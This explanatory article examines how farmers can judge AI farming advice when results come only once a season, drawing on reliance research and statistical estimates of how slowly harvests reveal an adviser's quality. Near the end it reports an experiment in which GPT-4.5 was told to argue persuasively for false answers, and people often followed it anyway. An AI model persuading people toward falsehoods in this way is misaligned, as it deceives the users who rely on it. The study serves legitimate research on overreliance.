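# Trust in AI Advice When Results Come Once a Season

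## Farm advice, reliance and a yearly outcome

Farmers have long taken advice on what to plant, when to sow and how much fertiliser to use. It comes from neighbours, seed and chemical dealers, and extension agents, whose job is to advise farmers. Some now comes from AI systems. One, Virtual Agronomist, had advised on over 250,000 plots in Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania, Malawi and Zambia by 2025, according to the International Fertilizer Association's *Executive Summary of Virtual Agronomist* (2025).

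Farming advice from an AI system is hard to check. Someone who asks for code can run it right away to see whether it works, but a farmer waits months for a harvest that also depends on rain, pests and luck. Agricultural economists have long studied how farmers come to rely on human advisers in these conditions, and what makes them stop. Research on reliance on AI is newer and mostly uses tasks that last minutes.

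### One field, from May to August

A hypothetical farmer grows about an acre of maize in Busia, a fairly poor district in western Kenya where the main growing season, the long rains, runs from March or April until July or August. In May her maize is knee high, which is the usual time for top dressing (applying fertiliser to a growing crop), and she asks a chatbot how much to apply. With a service like Virtual Agronomist, she first drops a pin at each corner of her field and confirms the satellite image. According to Farmer's Weekly's *Artificial intelligence in practice in Kenya*, the software then takes soil data from a digital map that estimates more than 20 properties at a resolution of 30 metres. The recommendation may rely on a model like the one in the Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT's *AgWise based site-specific and climate smart fertilizer advisory for long rains maize*,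 which learns to predict yield from past field trials and data on soil, terrain and climate.

The answer takes seconds. She buys fertiliser, spreads it and waits until August.

Even at harvest, a farmer may not fully know what the advice was worth. Duflo, Kremer and Robinson (2008), in *How High are Rates of Return to Fertilizer?*, ran six seasons of trials on real farms in Busia. Most of the families bought maize once their own store ran out, so the economists valued the extra maize at its peak price, just before the next harvest and about seven months after top dressing. By then the AI system giving the advice may also have changed. *Grower-in-the-loop AI for Deployable Precision Fertilisation in Sustainable Agriculture* (2026) covers three growing seasons of field trials in winter wheat. The first season tested an earlier model, the second tested fixed recommendations, and the third tested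 recommendations that a language model adjusted during the season. A grower who used the first harvest to judge the third version would be judging a system no longer in use.

Harvest results are noisy as well as delayed. Duflo and colleagues call their measure of the return on any one farm "very noisy", and among the 61 farmers who took part twice, the return in one trial did not predict the return in the other. Weighing maize from very small plots added error, but the trials also had an unfertilised plot alongside for comparison, which a farmer who fertilises her whole acre does not have. Weather alone can obscure the return. Rosenzweig and Udry (2019), in *External Validity in a Stochastic World*, report only a 5% chance that one year's estimate of the return to farm investment in Ghana or India falls within 30 percentage points of the long-run expectation.

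A farmer who has used a chatbot's advice can also compare her harvest with those of other farmers. A cousin who ignored the chatbot may have filled more sacks, and a woman she knows from church may have filled fewer. Economists call the people a farmer talks to about farming her information neighbours, whether or not their land is nearby. Their harvests give her extra evidence, but some of it is more useful than the rest. *Fertilizer response and nitrogen use efficiency in African smallholder maize farms* notes that soil and management vary over short distances on African smallholdings. *Understanding fertilizer adoption and effectiveness on maize in Zambia* (Burke, Frossard and colleagues, 2019) estimates responses across 1,453 fields, ranging from zero to 7 kg of maize per kg of fertiliser. The cousin's harvest may therefore differ because the field does. A drought affects everyone at once,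 which makes it a common shock, and she learns little more about the chatbot from twenty poor harvests than from one. In these conditions she can easily credit or blame the wrong cause, an error called misattribution.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, which Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define roughly as the expectation that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the situation is uncertain and she could lose something. They argue that trust guides how people use a machine they cannot fully understand. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the advice.

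Trust in advice and reliance on it often diverge. Pethe (2026), in *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, sketches a Kenyan farmer who photographs her maize leaves for an AI chat app, learns that she has fall armyworm, and cannot afford the spray that the app recommends. She may fully believe the diagnosis and still not rely on the treatment advice at all. Another farmer may follow a chatbot that she only half believes because she has no extension agent within reach.

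A person's reliance on an adviser is calibrated when she follows the advice as much as its expected accuracy, compared with her own, warrants. Following it more than that is over-reliance, and following it less is under-reliance. Both terms apply whatever her motive. Psychologists have separate terms for two common patterns, one of which is automation bias, the tendency to go along with automated advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, without adequate checking. It produces errors of commission, as when a farmer applies the recommended dose to a corner of the field where she knows crops do not respond to fertiliser. It also produces errors of omission, as when she does not walk the rows because the app sent no pest alert, and armyworms spread for a week before she notices.

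Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid an algorithm, especially after seeing it err, even when it does better than the alternative. The term goes back to experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015. In *Algorithm Aversion in Farmers' Intention to Use Decision Support Tools*, Massfeller, Hermann and colleagues (2025) asked 250 German arable farmers what they would pay for hypothetical fungicide advice from a human adviser and from an AI tool, each with a past success rate of 85, 90 or 95%. At the same difference in success rates, farmers who were more anxious about AI offered less for the tool relative to the human adviser.

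That survey gave its participants an adviser's success rate, which summarises a long record of advice and the outcomes that followed. The Busia farmer has no such figure. With one main harvest a year, she would need a decade to collect ten outcomes, and she would still have to guess what each season would have brought without the advice.

### Putting a number on it

Most experiments on reliance borrow a set-up from older research on human advice, the judge-advisor framework. As *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains, a "judge" receives advice and decides what to do with it. Where the choice is between accepting and rejecting, researchers count how often people switch to the adviser's answer. Where the answer is a quantity, such as kilograms of fertiliser, they can use the weight of advice:

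weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the farmer had planned to apply 20 kg, the chatbot recommends 50 kg, and she settles on 38 kg. She has moved 18 kg of the 30 kg between her plan and the advice, so the weight she gave the advice is 18 ÷ 30 = 0.6. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. A negative weight means she moved away from it. The measure is undefined when the advice matches her original plan.

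The formula cannot show whether 0.6 is too much or too little, but a standard result in statistics can, under simple assumptions. If both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the weight on the advice that minimises the expected squared error is h² ÷ (h² + a²), where h is the typical size of the human's error and a is that of the adviser's. If she usually misses the best dose by 20 kg and the chatbot by 10 kg, the best weight is 400 ÷ 500, or 0.8, so at 0.6 she under-relies slightly. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5, and 0.6 is slight over-reliance. She knows neither h nor a, and would have to learn them from her harvests.

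The average weight people place on AI advice depends on whether it includes those who didn't change their choice. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension portfolios, the mean weight was 0.51 without these 77 people and 0.41 with them. Real decisions also often involve more than one adviser. When participants in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) saw recommendations from two AI systems, weights of 0.37 and 0.28 on the two systems and 0.35 on their own first forecast best described their final forecasts.

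All of this requires recording the first estimate before the advice arrives, which is routine in a laboratory. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used the two-step procedure. Most of the 22 also used novices, and the review notes that little work follows how reliance changes over time. On a farm, researchers often see only what the farmer applied. If the Busia farmer had wanted to apply the full 50 kg but had money for only 30, her weight of advice would be 0.33, and an analyst who didn't know what she could afford might mistake that for distrust.

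### Good advice before a bad harvest

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, name two ways to judge whether a person was right to accept or reject advice. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if she accepted advice that proved correct or rejected advice that proved wrong. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if she accepted advice when the adviser could be expected to do better than she would, and rejected it otherwise. Outcome grading is the common method. All three approaches that Raees and Papangelis found in the literature sort decisions by whether the advice was correct. This does little harm when the task is to name a bird in a photograph, because the label shows whether the advice was correct.

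Judging reliance on advice by its outcome goes wrong when luck affects the result. Fok and Weld ask whether a patient made a mistake by seeing the best doctor in the world if the treatment happened to end badly. They also imagine two loan applications with identical details. The AI gives the same recommendation on both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcome, following the AI was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though nobody could have told the two applications apart.

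Such pairs are common in farming. Suppose the chatbot's dose beats the farmer's own in seven seasons out of ten, gains and losses are similar in size, and she can't tell in May which kind of season is coming. Her best policy is to follow the chatbot every time. Someone who grades reliance by outcome would mark her down for over-reliance in the other three seasons and, in those same seasons, would commend a neighbour who always rejects the advice.

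The Busia trials show the same thing with real maize. Half a teaspoon of top dressing per planting hole was the best choice of the doses tested, with a mean return of 36% over the season and a median of 24%. But when Duflo and colleagues compared the full range of results from fertilised and unfertilised plots, they found that below roughly the 13.5th percentile, fertilised plots earned less after subtracting the cost of the fertiliser. Bad advice could also appear to work. Kenya's Ministry of Agriculture recommended a full package of hybrid seed plus fertiliser at planting and again at top dressing, which raised yields by 91% on average but lost 39% of the money spent on it. A farmer who judged the package by the height of the crop would have thought it a success. Refusing it would have looked stubborn to the ministry, but on average it would have been the right decision.

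Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to measure reliance by grading a person's strategy. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when its recommendation differs from their own, and compare it with the reliance of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and maximises expected payoff. A person over-relies if they follow the AI more often than this ideal, and under-relies if they follow it less often. Some of the lost payoff comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. The rest, called discrimination loss, comes from following it on the wrong occasions. For example, a farmer who should take the advice in six particular seasons out of ten may take it in a different six. Because the loss is measured in payoffs, a farmer who over-relies on the AI loses no payoff when its recommended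 dose is exactly as good as their own.

Strategy grading works only if someone knows the odds. The half-teaspoon dose counts as a good bet because economists weighed the maize from some 200 plots. A farmer who rejected it without knowing those results under-relied by the researchers' standard, but she may still have acted sensibly on what she knew.

### What comes back, and when

Farmers can check some advice before harvest. J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes a chatbot, on trial in Kenya over WhatsApp, that handles fertiliser rates, planting schedules, weather forecasts and pests in a single conversation. Its answers differ greatly in how soon a farmer can tell whether they were right.

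| Advice | When the result arrives | Results in a year | What it takes to judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-day rain forecast | Within five days | Two dozen or more in one growing season | A look at the sky or a rain gauge |
| Pest diagnosis | Days for the pest's identity, longer for the treatment | A few | Someone who knows the pest, then an untreated patch |
| Fertiliser dose | About three months after top dressing | One or two | A comparison plot and an account of costs |
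| Monsoon-onset forecast | Weeks for the date, harvest for the sowing decision | One | The date of the rains, over many years |

A rain forecast is easier to judge than fertiliser advice because it proves right or wrong whether or not anyone acts on it. The farmer can count false alarms, which are forecast events that do not occur. With enough forecasts, she can also get a sense of their skill, which is how much better they do than a simple baseline such as the historical average. She cannot check a fertiliser dose this way, because she would have to compare her harvest with the one she would have had at a different dose. Within a few weeks she may see the leaves turn a darker green. This is a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that people use to predict a later one, but it does not show whether the extra maize will pay for the fertiliser.

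Farmers can check monsoon-onset forecasts, which matter most in South Asia, without a comparison plot because everyone can see when the rains begin. But these forecasts come only once a year, so a farmer who follows them for ten years sees fewer results than one who follows five-day forecasts for a single season. A farmer who delays sowing because of the forecast must also wait until harvest to learn whether the delay helped.

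When a farmer gets all these kinds of advice from one chatbot, its success with advice that is quickly tested can make the farmer more willing to trust advice that takes a season to test. Twenty good rain forecasts between April and July are a fair reason to believe the twenty-first, but they are weak evidence about a fertiliser dose, which probably rests on different data and a different model.

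## How much one harvest reveals about an adviser

Even a farmer who remembered every harvest and drew the right conclusion from each would need a long time to tell a good adviser from a useless one. The figures below are estimates of how long, based on probability theory. They are illustrative because they rest on simple assumptions about advice and yields, but they give a rough idea of the time needed and of which features of farming slow the learning most.

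### Yes-or-no advice

Suppose each year a chatbot tells the Busia farmer either to sow now or to wait a week, and by harvest she knows which would have been better. At the start, she believes the chatbot is either right 70% of the time or no better than a coin toss, and she thinks these are equally likely.

By Bayes' rule, she should multiply her odds after each harvest by the probability of that result from a good adviser, divided by its probability from a coin toss. Right advice multiplies the odds in the chatbot's favour by 0.7 ÷ 0.5, or 1.4, and wrong advice multiplies them by 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6. If the chatbot is right in seven years out of ten, as a 70% adviser would be on average, her odds after the decade are 1.4⁷ × 0.6³, or about 2.3 to 1. That leaves about a 30% chance that the chatbot's advice is no better than a coin toss.

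Suppose she wants odds of 20 to 1 before she calls the matter settled. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so she needs a total of ln 20, which is about 3.0. With a 70% adviser, the average harvest adds

0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6 ≈ 0.082

and 3.0 ÷ 0.082 is about 36 harvests. If the verdicts came daily, she would have her answer in about five weeks. With one a year, she needs 36 years.

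The statistician Abraham Wald developed the method behind this division in 1943, according to TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)*. He designed it for munitions factories, which wanted to judge a batch of shells while testing as few as possible. The tester updates the odds after every shell and stops once they pass a limit. The true average is slightly above 36, because the last right answer usually carries the odds a little past 20 to 1. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) reviews the mathematics of this overshoot. Here the overshoot cannot exceed the effect of one right answer, so the true average is between 36 and 41.

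A better method would not help her much. In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, as long as the observations are independent and the probabilities stay the same. If she also dropped the chatbot when the odds fell to 1 to 20, she would finish somewhat sooner, after about 33 harvests, but with a roughly 5% risk of dropping a good adviser.

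How long a farmer waits to reach 20 to 1 depends heavily on luck. Nine right answers in a row are enough, and a 70% adviser has about a 4% chance of starting that way. The standard deviation of the waiting time is nearly 30 harvests, so some farmers would wait twice the average. A sceptic who starts at 10 to 1 against the chatbot also waits longer, about 64 harvests on average.

A coin toss is also a weak standard of comparison, because an experienced farmer may choose the right sowing week 60% of the time without help. Telling a 70% adviser from a 60% one takes about 139 verdicts at the same odds.

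However, she can act before she is sure. If the chatbot is equally likely to be a 70% adviser or a coin toss, its expected accuracy is 60%, so following it already makes sense for someone who would otherwise guess. A farmer who is right 65% of the time on her own should switch once the odds pass 3 to 1 in favor of the 70% adviser, which takes about 13 harvests on average. Real farmers may act sooner. Macours (2024), in *The complexity of multidimensional learning in agriculture*, followed Kenyan farmers for six seasons after randomly inviting some to join trials of different input combinations. Adoption rose steadily even though participating reduced profits at first.

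### When the harvest gives the wrong verdict

So far we have assumed that the farmer always learns whether the advice was right. Suppose instead that luck makes good advice look bad, or bad advice look good, in 30% of seasons. An adviser who is right 70% of the time will then look right in 58% of seasons (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while a coin toss will still look right in 50%. The average harvest now adds only 0.013 to the total, so the farmer needs about 233 harvests instead of 36.

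The increase is so large because the evidence from each harvest grows roughly with the square of the adviser's visible advantage. That advantage has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 8, two-fifths of its former size, so each harvest now provides about a sixth as much evidence.

| How often the adviser is right | Verdicts needed if the harvest is always a true guide | Verdicts needed if the harvest misleads 30% of the time |
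|---|---|---|
| 60% | 149 | 935 |
| 70% | 36 | 233 |
| 80% | 16 | 103 |
| 90% | 8 | 57 |

*Average number of verdicts needed to tell the adviser from a coin toss at odds of 20 to 1, starting from even odds and ignoring overshoot.*

A harvest can mislead a farmer about the quality of the advice behind it, so even an adviser that is right nine times in ten would need more than 50 years of harvests to show that its advice is reliable. Daily rain forecasts avoid this problem, but five weeks is still a little too short to test them, because consecutive days often belong to the same wet or dry spell and so don't count as separate tests. TU Berlin warns that treating correlated observations as independent can make errors far more common than the tester intended.

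The figure of 233 also assumes that the farmer knows how often harvests mislead her. If she assumes that every harvest correctly shows whether the advice was good, she will multiply her odds by 1.4 after each apparent success and by 0.6 after each apparent failure. In 100 seasons with a 70% adviser, she would typically see 58 apparent successes and 42 apparent failures, and her odds would end at about 7 to 1 against the chatbot. Further seasons would make her surer of the wrong answer. A farmer who overrates harvests as evidence can therefore do worse than one who ignores them.

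### Comparing yields

A harvest contains more information than a yes or a no, because the farmer can weigh it. She could use the chatbot's fertiliser dose on one plot and her own dose on another, and compare the two every season. Piepho, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *One, two, three*, set out the standard formulas for planning such comparisons. With one pair of plots per season, the number of seasons is

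n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the difference between the plots ÷ effect²

The 1.96 allows at most a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

Suppose the chatbot's dose raises yields by 10%, and the yield of a single plot has a standard deviation of 30% of the average. If their yields vary independently, the difference between two plots has twice the variance of one plot, or 2 × 0.30² = 0.18. Detecting the gain would take 7.84 × 0.18 ÷ 0.10², or about 141 seasons.

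The farmer needs far fewer seasons if the plots are adjacent. Adjacent plots share the same rain and similar soil, so their yields rise and fall together, and much of the noise cancels when she subtracts one from the other. At a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the difference is a fifth of what it would be for uncorrelated plots, and she needs about 28 seasons. Agricultural advisers recommend this layout for the same reason. In an example from Oregon State University Extension, a county agent tells a farmer testing a new product to put the treated and untreated strips side by side, since soil differences are more likely to distort the result if the strips are at opposite ends of the field.

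If the farmer updated her odds after every harvest, as with the yes-or-no advice, she would reach 20 to 1 after an average of about 22 seasons with adjacent plots and 108 with unrelated ones. This assumes that she considers only two possibilities, a gain of exactly 10% and no gain. Weighing the maize therefore helps, but even with adjacent plots, reaching those odds would take most of a farming life.

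A gain of 10% may also be generous. In *Meta-analysis of the impacts of digital information interventions on agricultural development*, Beach, Milliken and colleagues (2025) combined estimates from 20 studies, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa, and found that digital advice raised yields by 6% on average. Those services date from 2005 to 2019, before farm chatbots built on large language models. In *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect in the Indian state of Odisha, where they offered a phone advice service to a random half of 13,675 rice farmers. In surveys covering two main seasons, farmers with access harvested 1.74% more rice per unit of land.

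| True gain in yield | Seasons needed, unrelated plots | Seasons needed, adjacent plots |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (assumed above) | 141 | 28 |
| 6% (average in Beach and colleagues) | 392 | 78 |
| 1.74% (Cole and colleagues) | about 4,700 | about 930 |

*One pair of plots per season, a standard deviation of 30%, and a correlation of 0.8 between adjacent plots.*

The last row is too pessimistic for a farmer who follows all the advice, who might well gain more than 1.74%. Cole and colleagues measured the effect of access to the service, and in the first season the average farmer with access picked up only 55% of the calls. But the farmer cares about profit, which is noisier than yield. Before the trial, the researchers calculated that measuring the effect on profit precisely would take a survey about ten times as large.

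### When the benefit depends on the weather

The formula assumes that good advice brings the same gain every year, which Rosenzweig and Udry give good reason to doubt. In their data from Ghana and India, the return on money farmers spend at planting depends heavily on the rain that follows, and swings in world crop prices change the return by similar amounts. The same advice can therefore be worth a lot one year and nothing the next.

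This limits how much a farmer can learn by adding plots. If the gain were always 10%, three adjacent pairs would cut the 28 seasons to between nine and ten. But if the gain averages 10% and varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the farmer would need about 27 seasons with three pairs. Even with unlimited plots, the farmer would need about 18, because every plot on the farm has the same weather in the same year. Pooling results with farmers in the same district is limited in the same way. Researchers also cannot easily avoid the problem by comparing wet and dry places in a single year. When Rosenzweig and Udry tried this across 75 Ghanaian villages, they did not get the same results as when they followed farmers from one year to the next.

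Some advice helps mainly in bad years. In Odisha, the clearest gains came in places hit by certain kinds of bad weather. Cole and colleagues estimate that farmers with access to the service harvested 9% more than those without it where concentrated heavy rain had submerged fields in the first year. But the service made almost no difference where rivers flooded suddenly early in the second season. A farmer with ordinary weather might see little benefit and conclude that the advice was useless, even if it would have helped in a bad year.

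Plant breeders face a similar problem with drought-tolerant seed. Bt cotton, which carries a gene for insect resistance, spread among small farmers in India, China and South Africa at unprecedented speed. *Stochastic Benefit Streams, Learning, and Technology Diffusion* argues that drought-tolerant varieties will not spread as fast, because farmers will find their benefits harder to assess. The vulnerable farmers whom the seed is meant to help may be the slowest to adopt it. If an adviser's benefit likewise appeared in only one year in five, the 28 seasons with adjacent plots would take roughly 140 years.

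### What simulated farmers learn about fertiliser

Bold, Kaizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Lemon Technologies and Adoption*, used measured yields to study how quickly a Ugandan farmer could tell from her harvests whether the fertiliser in her local shop was any good. A buyer cannot see how much nitrogen a bag contains, just as the Busia farmer cannot see how good the chatbot's model is.

Researchers grew maize on 450 small plots at five research stations to find out how noisy the evidence is. Some plots received genuine urea, a fertiliser that is 46% nitrogen. Others received urea diluted with sand to 34, 23 or 11% nitrogen, or no urea. The researchers combined these five levels with three kinds of seed and grew each combination on 30 plots, with staff who did not know which plot had received what. With ordinary farmers' seed, each percentage point of nitrogen added about 49 kg of maize per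 hectare. Yields still varied between plots with identical treatment, with a standard deviation of 770 kg per hectare.

They then simulated farmers who update by Bayes' rule. These farmers know the average maize yield at each level of nitrogen and how noisy harvests are. They don't know how diluted their fertiliser is, so they start by treating every level from pure urea to pure sand as equally likely. Fertiliser counts as profitable if it returns at least 25%, which it does as long as no more than 17% of the nitrogen is missing.

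The simulated farmers detect very bad fertiliser quickly. If more than 55% of the nitrogen is missing, one typical harvest gives strong evidence (odds of at least ten to one) that the fertiliser is unprofitable. Three harvests are enough if more than 42% is missing, and five if more than 37% is. But the average sample the researchers bought in Ugandan shops was missing 31%, and at that level even ten harvests are too few. The evidence in favour of good fertiliser, with less than a tenth of its nitrogen missing, is also still mostly weak after ten harvests.

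Fertiliser in the middle of the quality range is hard to judge because the difference in yield is small compared with the noise. Average shop fertiliser yields only about 300 kg per hectare less than fertiliser right at the profitability line, while the noise is 770 kg. The evidence from one harvest is half the square of the ratio of these two numbers, or about 0.08. This is almost the same as the evidence from one clear verdict on a 70% adviser, so a farmer trying to tell just these two qualities apart would again need about 37 harvests to reach odds of 20 to 1.

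Noise also misleads individual farmers. In a second version of the simulation, harvests depended partly on luck, and the researchers drew each farmer's fertiliser from the range of qualities they had found in shops. After five harvests, 12.5% of the farmers were willing to pay the market price, but just under two-thirds of those farmers had unprofitable fertiliser and had been lucky. After 20 harvests, about one farmer in five was willing to pay, and roughly half of those were still wrong.

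Bold and colleagues also gave simulated farmers nearly pure urea and the beliefs that real farmers had reported in a survey. After five harvests, only 16% of the simulated farmers had strong evidence that the urea was profitable. That share fell below 10% with 50% more noise and rose to 50% when the noise was halved. An honest seller could build a reputation in such a market, but it would take years. It is disputed whether fertiliser in the region is so diluted, but this doesn't affect how fast a farmer could detect a given level of dilution.

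The pattern would probably be similar for an AI adviser. Farmers would soon drop a chatbot whose doses regularly ruined the crop, but they could spend decades using one whose doses were slightly worse than their own. They would also struggle to recognise a very good one. Advice that is usually sound but destroys a crop once in twenty years could also go unnoticed, since seasons without a disaster only put an upper limit on how often disasters happen.

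The model makes learning from harvests easier than it is in real farming in at least two ways. It counts ten plots in one season the same as ten seasons on one plot, which is doubtful because the weather changes between seasons. It also takes its noise from carefully managed research plots. On the plots with ordinary seed and no fertiliser, the standard deviation was 29% of the average yield, close to the 30% assumed earlier. In national surveys of Ugandan farmers using traditional methods, the figure was between 26 and 55% within single survey rounds and 70% when the researchers pooled all four. At 70%, the farmer with two adjacent plots would need about 154 seasons instead of 28. A larger test plot would help, because some of the random variation averages out, but many farmers cannot afford to risk much land or money on a test.

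### An adviser that changes between harvests

All these calculations assume that the adviser stays the same while the farmer gathers evidence. That may be nearly true of a seed variety or a cautious uncle, but it is often untrue of a chatbot, because its developer may update it between harvests.

A simple way to allow for this is to discount old seasons. Let the latest season count as 1, the one before it as λ (a number between 0 and 1), the one before that as λ², and so on. However long the record grows, its total value cannot exceed

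1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − λ)

seasons. If each season counts for 90% of the next, a lifetime of harvests is worth at most ten. For the 70% adviser with clear verdicts, the farmer's odds would on average settle near 2.3 to 1, where they stood after a single decade with an adviser that never changed. To build up the 36 seasons' worth that she needs for 20 to 1, λ would have to be at least 0.97. In other words, a year of updates could cost the record no more than about 3% of its value.

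AI companies now replace their leading models several times a year, so a chatbot that runs on the latest one may change more than once between top dressing and harvest. Suppose it has three updates between harvests and each preserves 80% of the record's relevance. Then λ is 0.8³, or about 0.51, and the whole record is worth about two seasons of evidence. If each update preserves 95%, the record is worth about seven. Nobody knows the right percentage for a real farm chatbot. It depends on how much the update changes the advice, which a farmer has little way of finding out.

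How much past harvests reveal about the adviser also depends on which part of the system changed. If a separate crop model calculates the dose and the language model only puts it into words, a new language model may leave the dose untouched. Old harvests would then still be just as good evidence about the dose, even if the chatbot sounded different. If the language model adjusts the dose itself, much more of the record is in doubt. A developer could help by telling farmers when the method behind a recommendation changes, and by leaving that method alone when updating other parts of the system.

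These problems are much smaller for daily advice. A farmer can check 36 rain forecasts against the weather in five or six weeks, perhaps before the next update arrives, and start again after it.

Bold and colleagues simulated an extreme form of the problem, in which farmers receive fertiliser of a new quality every round. After five harvests, 6.4% of the simulated farmers were willing to pay the market price, about half as many as when quality stayed constant. After 15 harvests, the share had fallen to 5%, while among farmers with constant quality it had risen to 17.9%. The researchers considered constant quality the more realistic assumption for fertiliser. When they bought samples from nine shops every month, quality varied about five times as much between shops as within the same shop over time. The simulation with changing quality may be a better model for a frequently updated chatbot.

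Updates can make advice worse as well as better, and a farmer would be slow to notice. Statisticians study this problem as changepoint detection, and Bartroff and Tartakovsky trace much of its theory to the mathematician Gary Lorden. Suppose an update lowers the adviser's accuracy from 70% to 50%. Even if the farmer knew the date of the update, started a new count that day and could always tell whether the advice had been right, she would need about 34 annual harvests to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the adviser had got worse.

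## Reliance before any outcome is known

In May the Busia farmer must decide whether to follow the chatbot with no harvest to judge it by. She learns so slowly from harvests that her initial belief can guide her for years. Suppose she thinks the odds are 10 to 1 that the chatbot picks the right sowing week 70% of the time rather than 50%, but the true figure is 50%. If she can pick the right week 65% of the time on her own, she should stop following the chatbot once her odds drop below 3 to 1. That takes about 14 harvests on average if she can always tell from the harvest whether the advice was right, and about 93 if she judges wrongly 30% of the time.

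Psychologists have studied what people go by in the meantime, usually by giving them quizzes or predictions and withholding the answers.

### The effort of checking

Research on this began with cockpits and control rooms. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley described two bad habits in the use of automation, misuse (relying on it too much) and disuse (neglecting it). Researchers still use their terms, as Liu (2026) does in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*. Two years later Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students operate a simple flight simulator, some of them with a computer that monitored the gauges. The computer was usually right, but the gauges, which the students could see, were always right. Students with the computer made the two kinds of error that define automation bias. They made errors of omission, missing more problems than students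 who had only the gauges when the computer gave no alert, and many made errors of commission, following the computer's instructions when the gauges contradicted them.

In a 2000 follow-up, students made fewer such errors when they expected to be held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This suggests some of the bias came from not bothering to check.

A farmer who gets a pest alert can check it, much as those students could, by walking the rows. She can't check a fertiliser dose this way. She can ask a dealer or a neighbour, which takes time and perhaps a bus fare, but they don't know how the season will turn out either. However diligent she is, she has to judge the dose by something other than its result.

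### Five conversations with an adviser

The fullest test of how people respond to advice without seeing results is *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). In four experiments, participants first answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked which is smoother, a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth of the same size. Each question had two possible answers, and students in the first two experiments got 49% right, about the same as guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

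The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. In the first two experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers instructed it to argue for the correct answer in all four conversations, in two of them, or in none. They also told it to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make false statements. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched.

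| Experiment and adviser | Fifth question | Feedback after each conversation? | Adviser right 4 times out of 4 | Right 2 out of 4 | Right 0 out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI | One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, AI | One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, AI | One the student had right and felt sure about | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, AI | One the student had right and felt sure about | No | 38% | – | 48% |
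| 4, AI | One the participant felt sure about, rightly or wrongly | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human | One the participant felt sure about, rightly or wrongly | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

*Share of participants who switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation, from Jones and colleagues.*

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. Over the first four conversations, the share of disagreements in which students switched to the AI's answer rose from 80% to 95% when the AI was always right and fell from 56% to 35% when it was always wrong. Yet in the fifth conversation, 61% of the students whose AI had been wrong every time switched to its answer. They had little confidence in their own answers to that question, and the researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance.

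The second experiment repeated the first with 128 other students who got no feedback, and the adviser's track record made no difference. An AI that had argued for four false answers in a row persuaded 89% of students in the fifth conversation, and one that had argued for four correct answers persuaded 90%.

In the third experiment, a harder test of the AI's influence, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. The fifth conversation was about a question the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, so the AI always argued for a wrong answer. With feedback, 67% of students gave in to the AI that had been right before and 21% to the one that had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

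Switching turned out to be a mistake for all of these students, but some had good reasons to do it. Each student had already discussed four of their confident answers, two of which were wrong by design. Students who got feedback and had the reliable AI therefore knew that it had been right all four times and they had been right only twice, so following it a fifth time was a sensible bet, even though it failed. Following an AI known to have been wrong all four times, as 61% of students did in the first experiment, is harder to defend. With only two possible answers, students who knew that the AI was consistently wrong could have used its advice by picking the other answer.

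Feedback may also have worked by showing students both how good the AI was and how bad their own confident answers were. A farmer learns much less from a harvest about either the AI or her own judgment. One clear result is enough to tell an adviser that is always right from one that is always wrong, but it takes dozens of clear harvests to tell an adviser that is right 70% of the time from a coin toss. A farmer in her first few seasons with a chatbot is therefore closer to the students without feedback.

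### Where reliance starts

Reliance on the AI was high from the first conversation and mostly fell when feedback exposed errors. Jones and colleagues had expected people to be wary of an unfamiliar AI and to rely on it more as it proved itself. In the fourth experiment, participants sided with the AI in 83% of first conversations in which it disagreed with them, before it had any track record.

High reliance at the start can be reasonable. Someone guessing at a physics question may have good reason to defer to an AI if they have found such systems reliable on similar questions. The problem was that, without feedback, people relied on a consistently wrong adviser as much after four conversations as they had at the start.

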